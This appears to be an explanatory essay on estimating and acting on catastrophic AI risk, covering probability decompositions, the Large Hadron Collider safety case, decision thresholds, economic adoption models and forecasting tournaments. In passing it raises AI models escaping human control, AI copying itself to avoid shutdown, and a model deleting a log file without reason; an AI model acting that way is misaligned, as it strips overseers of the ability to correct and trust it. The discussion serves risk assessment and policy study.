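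In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) list four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might never build extremely powerful AI. Governments might ban it. If people do build it, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any system that tried. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. The philosophers think all four face serious difficulties, and conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%.

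The two methods have the same mathematical form, because in both, disaster requires several things to go wrong together. But people using them answer different questions, which can greatly change the result. Consider a cautious person who gives any speculative claim a 30% chance of being true. If she applies this to six steps that must all occur for disaster to happen, she puts the danger at 0.07%. If she applies it to four ways to survive, each has a 70% chance of failing, and she puts the danger at 24%. The second estimate is more than 300 times the first, although she was equally sceptical both times.

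Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". That is a good reason to use it, since optimists should have to explain how things will go well, just as pessimists have to explain how they will go badly. It is also a reason to use other approaches alongside it, because the way someone divides up the question can introduce a hidden presumption, and a person who calculates the risk only one way may mistake that presumption for a finding.

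The remedy is to estimate the risk both ways and look for the source of any difference. Carlsmith rewrote his six-step argument for danger as a list of reasons why people might be fine, and adjusted his figures until the two versions agreed. He doubted that this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. Estimates from someone who had never seen either version would be a better test.

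In a long chain of steps, people can also easily forget what they have already assumed. Carlsmith's fifth step already assumes that AI systems have done more than $1 trillion of damage and that people have failed to prevent it. Anyone estimating what happens next should picture the institutions of that world, which may be less competent than the estimator would like to think. Someone who pictures a well-run world at every step will underestimate the risk.

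Each list can also leave something out. Carlsmith notes that AI might cause a catastrophe in ways that do not need all six of his steps, so the true risk is higher than the product of their probabilities. If the other list omits a way to survive, the true risk is lower than that list implies. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, replying to Cappelen and his colleagues, argues that their list suits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. Widespread use of AI might slowly weaken a society's institutions, as years of deregulation weakened the banks before a financial crisis. Even if AI then stopped improving, a shock could bring those institutions down, so success in one of the four ways might not be enough.

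Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from Cappelen and his colleagues do not confirm each other. Carlsmith's figure covers the years to 2070, while Cappelen and his colleagues consider a few thousand years and include outcomes in which humans survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. Their figure also comes from an example in which they set every chance at 50% instead of estimating each one separately.

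### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would sink into the Earth and consume it. Nobody could safely test this by trial and error, so physicists had to reason from what they already knew. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued for the collider's safety in layers, so that if one layer failed, the next would still support the conclusion.

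Giddings and Mangano began with the reasons to think that any black holes would vanish at once. The collider could make them only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at tiny distances. Even then, physicists expect small black holes to evaporate, as Stephen Hawking predicted, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Several separate lines of reasoning support his prediction, but his original derivation used some doubtful assumptions, so Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if he was wrong.

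Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 trillion electronvolts, compared with 14 trillion for the collider. If such collisions made black holes that destroyed planets, the Earth should have disappeared long ago. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay inside it.

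Giddings and Mangano closed part of the gap by considering electric charge. A charged black hole would lose energy as it passed through matter, so the Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have both lasted for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

That left black holes that lost their charge without evaporating. Physicists have no consistent theory in which this happens, but Giddings and Mangano assumed it could. Such black holes might pass through both the Earth and the Sun. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black hole inside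 white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars. But astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous distance remains.

At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in dense stars. They still concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Old white dwarfs would be almost impossible to find if these black holes were dangerous, but are just what astronomers should expect if they are not. In Bayes's rule, the likelihood ratio of danger to safety is therefore close to zero. Finding no trace of a disaster is powerful evidence here because cosmic rays have been striking these stars for billions of years.

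The layers also avoid much of the risk that a single flaw would defeat them all, because an error that broke the first layer could strengthen the second. Quantum theory predicts that black holes would evaporate and lose their charge for similar reasons. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they may well be wrong about the loss of charge too, in which case the black holes would stay charged and the Earth and the Sun would stop them.

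### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Physicists never published a figure for the chance of disaster. The legal scholar Eric Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Mangano once spoke of a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson objects that the chance that the estimate itself is wrong is much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

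P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

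Ord and his co-authors used retractions of scientific papers to judge how often arguments are flawed. One estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

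One worry about an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, was that collisions would produce "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe that they survived.

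When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake, however, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. A flaw in an argument for safety is not in itself evidence of danger. Finding one should return the estimated probability of danger to roughly what it would have been without the argument, given the prior and any other evidence.

Ord and his co-authors wanted stronger evidence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there was a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They said that nobody really knew this last probability, and that it would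 be too bold to assume it was so low without a substantial argument.

Giddings and Mangano had already supplied a good part of what Ord and his co-authors rightly asked for. The Earth would be in danger only if extra dimensions existed, the black holes lasted, and the evidence from old stars was misleading. A mistake in one calculation would not make all of these true. The formula is most worrying when a safety case depends on a single chain of reasoning, and Ord and his co-authors themselves praise the use of several independent arguments. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that there is a danger. Outside checking was especially valuable because Mangano worked at CERN.

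Some readers feared that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper and conclude that, even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, a reader who started with a report's figure of one in a billion should still raise it to about one in ten million.

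The formula makes little difference to an estimate of 10%, because a small chance of error hardly changes a number that is already large. It matters a great deal for AI developers who want to show that a risk is tiny. Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping human control, the limit Wasil and colleagues suggested. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1% chance of an escape if it is, the overall risk is about 11 in 100,000. The developer also has no natural evidence comparable to the white dwarfs, because AI models don't occur in nature.

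The same correction applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone may have an argument that advanced AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and they would put the danger at 10% without it, they should put the danger at about 81%.

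## How do the stakes turn a probability into a decision?

A regulator might put the chance that a new AI model is dangerous at 1.6% after three good tests and at 8.6% after three poor ones. To decide whether to let the company release it, she also has to know how much people would gain from a safe model and how much they would lose from a dangerous one.

Let *p* be the probability of danger. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, releasing a dangerous one brings a loss *L*, and holding the model back brings nothing. On average, release then brings (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is above zero only if

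*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which going ahead is worse than not doing so. If the loss would be 20 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The regulator should then allow the release if the probability of danger is 1.6% and refuse it if the probability is 8.6%.

Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, and a rough ratio is often enough. If she thinks the loss would be between 10 and 50 times the benefit, the threshold is between 2.0% and 9.1%. A danger of 1.6% is acceptable anywhere in that range, while a danger of 8.6% is acceptable only if the threshold is near the top.

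If the possible loss is 20 times the benefit, the company has to make the regulator more than 95% sure that its model is safe. This demanding standard of proof follows from the unequal stakes. She never presumed that the model was dangerous, although the standard makes it look as if she did. For a spelling checker that could at worst cause a few embarrassing letters, the benefit might be 20 times the loss, and by the same formula she should allow it unless she was more than 95% sure that it was faulty. Two people who argue about which presumption is right may therefore disagree only about how bad the worst outcome would be, which they can investigate.

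### Courts and laboratories

An earlier version of the formula comes from law. In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan asked how sure a jury should be before it convicts. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) sets out Kaplan's answer. If convicting an innocent person does harm *I* and acquitting a guilty one does harm *G*, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above *I*/(*I* + *G*). If a wrongful conviction is 10 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs to be about 91% sure. If the two are equally bad, it only needs to think guilt more likely than not.

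Two years later, Justice John Harlan cited Kaplan in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A juvenile court had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, although the judge acknowledged that he was not convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held that the finding required proof to that standard. Harlan wrote that the choice of standard "should, in a rational world, reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" of the two kinds of error.

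Ligertwood objects to letting juries weigh the harms of a wrong verdict for each defendant. Suppose an unemployed man with a criminal record and no family is accused of burglary in a town that has had a series of them. A jury might think that freeing him if he is guilty would do the town great harm, and that jailing him if he is innocent would do very little. Under Kaplan's formula, the jury could then convict him on slight evidence, which the law forbids. This is a good reason to fix the standard in advance for a whole class of cases, as Harlan's argument allows. A regulator could set one threshold for all software that runs power grids before knowing which company will apply.

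Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

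Some philosophers reply that scientists can avoid such judgments by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. His answer isn't convincing, because an engineer can have a credence of 0.2 that a blackout will occur without first deciding that 0.2 is certain enough to accept.

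Heather Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, and its seven experts could not easily agree, so they settled the matter by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and calling them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Hiding from pathologists which rats received the dioxin would not fully solve this, because high doses visibly damage the liver.

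People who test AI models make similar choices. If a model deletes a log file for no clear reason, a tester has to decide whether to record a failure. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of error when they make such judgments. But if the tester records every doubtful case as a failure because a catastrophe would be terrible, and the regulator then applies a threshold of 4.8% for the same reason, they have counted the stakes twice. The tester can avoid this by reporting clear failures and doubtful cases separately. Testers can't leave every small judgment to the regulator in this way, but they can leave the ones that would change the result.

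### Waiting for better evidence

The regulator's third option is to wait and learn more. Suppose a perfect test of the model would take a year. At a 1.6% probability of danger, releasing the model now is worth about 0.66*B* on average. If she waits, she will release it only if the test shows it is safe, and there is a 98.4% chance of that. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay removes less than about 32% of the benefit. In general, waiting is better if the share of the benefit lost is smaller than the odds of danger multiplied by *L*/*B*.

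If the model would be useful for ten years, a year's delay might lose a tenth of its benefit, and she should wait. If a better model will replace it in two years, the delay might lose half the benefit, and she should release it now. If the probability of danger is 8.6%, she would not release it now anyway, so she should wait for a free and perfect test if any of the benefit will remain.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the new test catches only half of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. It is worth waiting for only if the delay destroys less than about 12% of the benefit. If it catches just 10% of dangerous models, it is not worth any delay, because she would release the model whatever the result. A failure would raise her estimate of the danger from 1.6% to only about 3%, which is still below the threshold. People who call for more testing should be able to say which result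 would change the decision.

These calculations treat a release as final. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model after it had done a tenth of the damage, the loss would fall from 20*B* to 2*B*, and the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 33%. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) has proposed looking for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, which he describes as a form of insurance. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

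In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping a choice open, using the development of wild land as their example. A government can leave a valley wild and dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley after building the dam. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of this chance option value. It can be a reason to wait even for someone who does not mind taking risks, although the dam may still be valuable enough to build at once.

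Expecting to learn more about a risk can justify either more caution or less. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that someone who expects scientists to find out how to deal with a pollutant may reasonably emit more of it today. Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a medicine arrives.

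### Economic models of when to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that AI will turn out to have disastrous uses, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using AI at that point could not go back to older methods, and would suffer damage worth between one and five times their output. If no disaster happens, the estimated chance that one ever will falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

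The best policy in this example is to begin with the industries where AI could do the least damage and add the others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. They find that private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and that a government could improve the outcome by taxing AI use or temporarily keeping it out of the most dangerous industries.

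The figure of 40 years depends heavily on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger just as quickly whether or not anyone uses AI, which favours waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people learn about the danger by using AI, trying it early in a few industries may be better. They also say that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers extinction instead of damage to output. He supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Americans today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and benefit less from each further gain, so they should stop using AI when they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

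How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one-in-three chance of not surviving. Under a more cautious but equally standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Both results assume a risk of 1% a year. If the risk is 2% a year, they should not start at all under either assumption.

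The more cautious assumption is that wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. Jones's figures imply that even infinite riches would raise wellbeing only from 6 units to 7, with death at zero. The benefit is then 1 and the loss is 6, so the threshold for a single gamble is 1/7, or about 14%. Jones finds that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and slowed ageing, because longer lives are the same kind of good as the lives at risk.

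Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up", and his basic model does not let people make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety research, even if people are as willing to gamble as Jones assumes in his less cautious case.

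Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centers on longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The benefit is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the threshold is about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

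Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk of 97%, because waiting might make the launch safer. In most of his examples, the best delay is at most a few years. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it, when researchers can study the finished system. If safety tests are available, he would launch early when they go well and later when they go badly, instead of fixing a date.

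These delays are short because people die during the wait. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year, so another year of safety work has to cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk from AI with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If the other threats amount to 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra work cuts the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

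The two rules differ in whose interests they count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader worried that people would justify a vague enthusiasm for speed with a calculation that leaves out most moral and practical problems. A defender replied that a view can be worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His anger is easier to understand if one thinks human extinction would be far worse than eight billion separate deaths.

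### When the loss is enormous

Suppose an AI system would save 80 million lives if it is safe and kill all eight billion people if it is not. Expected deaths exceed expected lives saved once the probability that it is unsafe passes about 1%. If we also count 10 million billion people who might live in the future, this threshold falls to about 8 in a billion. No test could show that the probability is that low, so the size of the loss would determine the decision before anyone examined the system. If we treat ruin as an infinite loss, the threshold is zero.

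Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him something much more valuable the next day. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, then raises the promised reward until it is large enough to make up for even that tiny probability, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

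One reply is that the promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. If the chance that the mugger can deliver a reward falls faster than the reward grows, he gains nothing by raising it. This reply is reasonable for a mugger who can name any number, but the number of people an extinction would kill does not depend on who warns of it. Another reply is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, as Jones's more cautious assumption does for wealth. That stops the threshold from falling to zero, but someone still has to choose the limit.

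A rule of ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million works better if it applies to a whole project rather than to each step. Otherwise, a company could divide a dangerous project into a thousand steps, each with a risk just under the limit, and ignore a total risk of almost one in a thousand.

None of these replies helps much against people who think AI has a 5% or 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair when someone argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should stop a technology, but not when someone gives evidence for a chance of several per cent. Critics who think that figure is too high should dispute the evidence.

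### Who gains and who loses

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who take a risk may not be the people who suffer from it. Suppose a company worth $10 billion would earn another $10 billion from a safe system, while a dangerous one would do $200 billion of damage. The threshold for society is 4.8%, but the company's own threshold is 50% because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It could calculate correctly and still release a system whose probability of being dangerous is about ten times society's threshold.

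People outside the company also have different thresholds. Jones points out that people on low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk than rich people. Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick, who may not live to benefit from a later launch. These are good reasons, but acting on them would also expose healthy children to the risk.

Imposing a risk can be unfair even when the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. If a national rollout of the grid system would save every household a little money but might leave one remote town without power for a winter, the total savings could outweigh the town's expected loss. The town's residents could agree with that calculation and still object. The company might pay them, give them a backup supply, or leave their town out. If it can do none of these, a government can refuse the rollout as unfair without exaggerating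 the system's danger.

### If a rival builds it anyway

The formula also assumes that nothing happens if the company holds back. Suppose its model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, just above the threshold, and a rival is about to release one with a 10% chance. If releasing first would make the rival give up, the company should release, because a 5% risk is better than a 10% risk. If the rival will go ahead regardless, a second release raises the total risk to 14.5% when the two dangers are independent, and the company should hold back. So a company that defends its release by saying someone else will build the technology also has to show that going first would stop them.

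The rival can make the same argument. If each company believes it is the more careful one, both will release models that neither would have released without a rival. An agreement to wait could leave both better off, if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers how long a leading AI developer could wait before a rival caught up if there were no such agreement. He takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of losing control. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator could keep the risk close to 1% a month without delaying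 any stage of development by more than a year.

In his main example, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, which by then takes a smaller share of its computers because it has more of them. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 8% risk is still above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should wait longer if it could also hold back its rival.

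Gan's plan depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57% as productive as his main estimate assumes, no plan can stay within the limits on both risk and delay, and the regulator will have to relax one of them.

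## What if experts cannot agree on the probability?

A decision threshold is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it. Suppose a regulator's threshold for allowing a new kind of AI is 4.8%, and she asks 22 well-informed people how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Half say about 0.1%, which means she should allow it, and half say about 20%, which means she should not. In 2023, researchers brought together two groups who disagreed by about this much and asked them to spend eight weeks finding out why.

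### The 2022 tournament

The researchers worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They had come across the disagreement a year earlier while running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They exchanged written arguments over four stages and could win money for persuading others.

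According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and few people changed their minds. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists the medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, an eightfold difference.

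Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this disagreement puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes's rule. They suggest that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, because their forecasts for 2100 could not be proved wrong any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

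The format may also have kept participants from agreeing. One recalled waiting more than a week for most replies and forgetting the argument by the time they came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a threat to humanity, so the experts' median estimate is a poor guide to what scientists in general think.

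The wording of the question can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, people asked to state the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had already thought about the question or were used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

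### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

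The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start of the study to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why their estimates changed. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

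Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human abilities in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a collapse in human wellbeing, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30%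 for the sceptics.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would change their views. The institute still expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

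One reader of these results attributed them to an unequal burden of proof. Sceptics can simply point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, the reader argued, while concerned people need a long argument to explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but added that a position earns no credit in forecasting for being harder to defend. If long arguments about the future are usually wrong, this one probably is too, even if that seems unfair to the people making it. The second reader is right, but the size of the remaining risk depends on how often such arguments fail. If nine in ten fail, a one-in-ten chance that this one is correct could still leave a risk of several per cent.

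Scientists who work with their rivals seldom abandon their theories either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What had changed by 2026

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the 172. Forecasters had expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and AI to improve much more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual results probabilities between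 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%.

Each of these four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure is much lower, because the same rapid improvement in language models helped to produce all four. The results are also little help in judging who is right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants who did best had no distinctive view of long-term risks.

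Superforecasters have since raised their expectations. In the institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

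In May and June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median for 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These medians differ by a factor of five, while the estimates of the two groups in 2023 ended up more than 160 times apart. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress until 2030 can therefore explain only a small part of that gap.

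AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026, four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% for the panel's experts. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how much worse they do on unusual ones. The models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent of the human ones.

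| Who | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
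| Panel experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12.3% |

The AI researchers' figure comes from a survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used for comparison. Their mean answer was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. These rows cannot show whether the danger has grown since 2022, because both the people and the questions changed. The questions can also be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in an early question to predict what other panellists would later say, but reported their answers as the probability of the event itself. It corrected its account after a reader complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

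Individual experts' estimates range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people often mean different things by "doom" and give no date. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Experts may agree more about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

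### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should ignore all AI risk probabilities. They considered three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The remaining method is personal judgement, which they think amounts to putting numbers on feelings.

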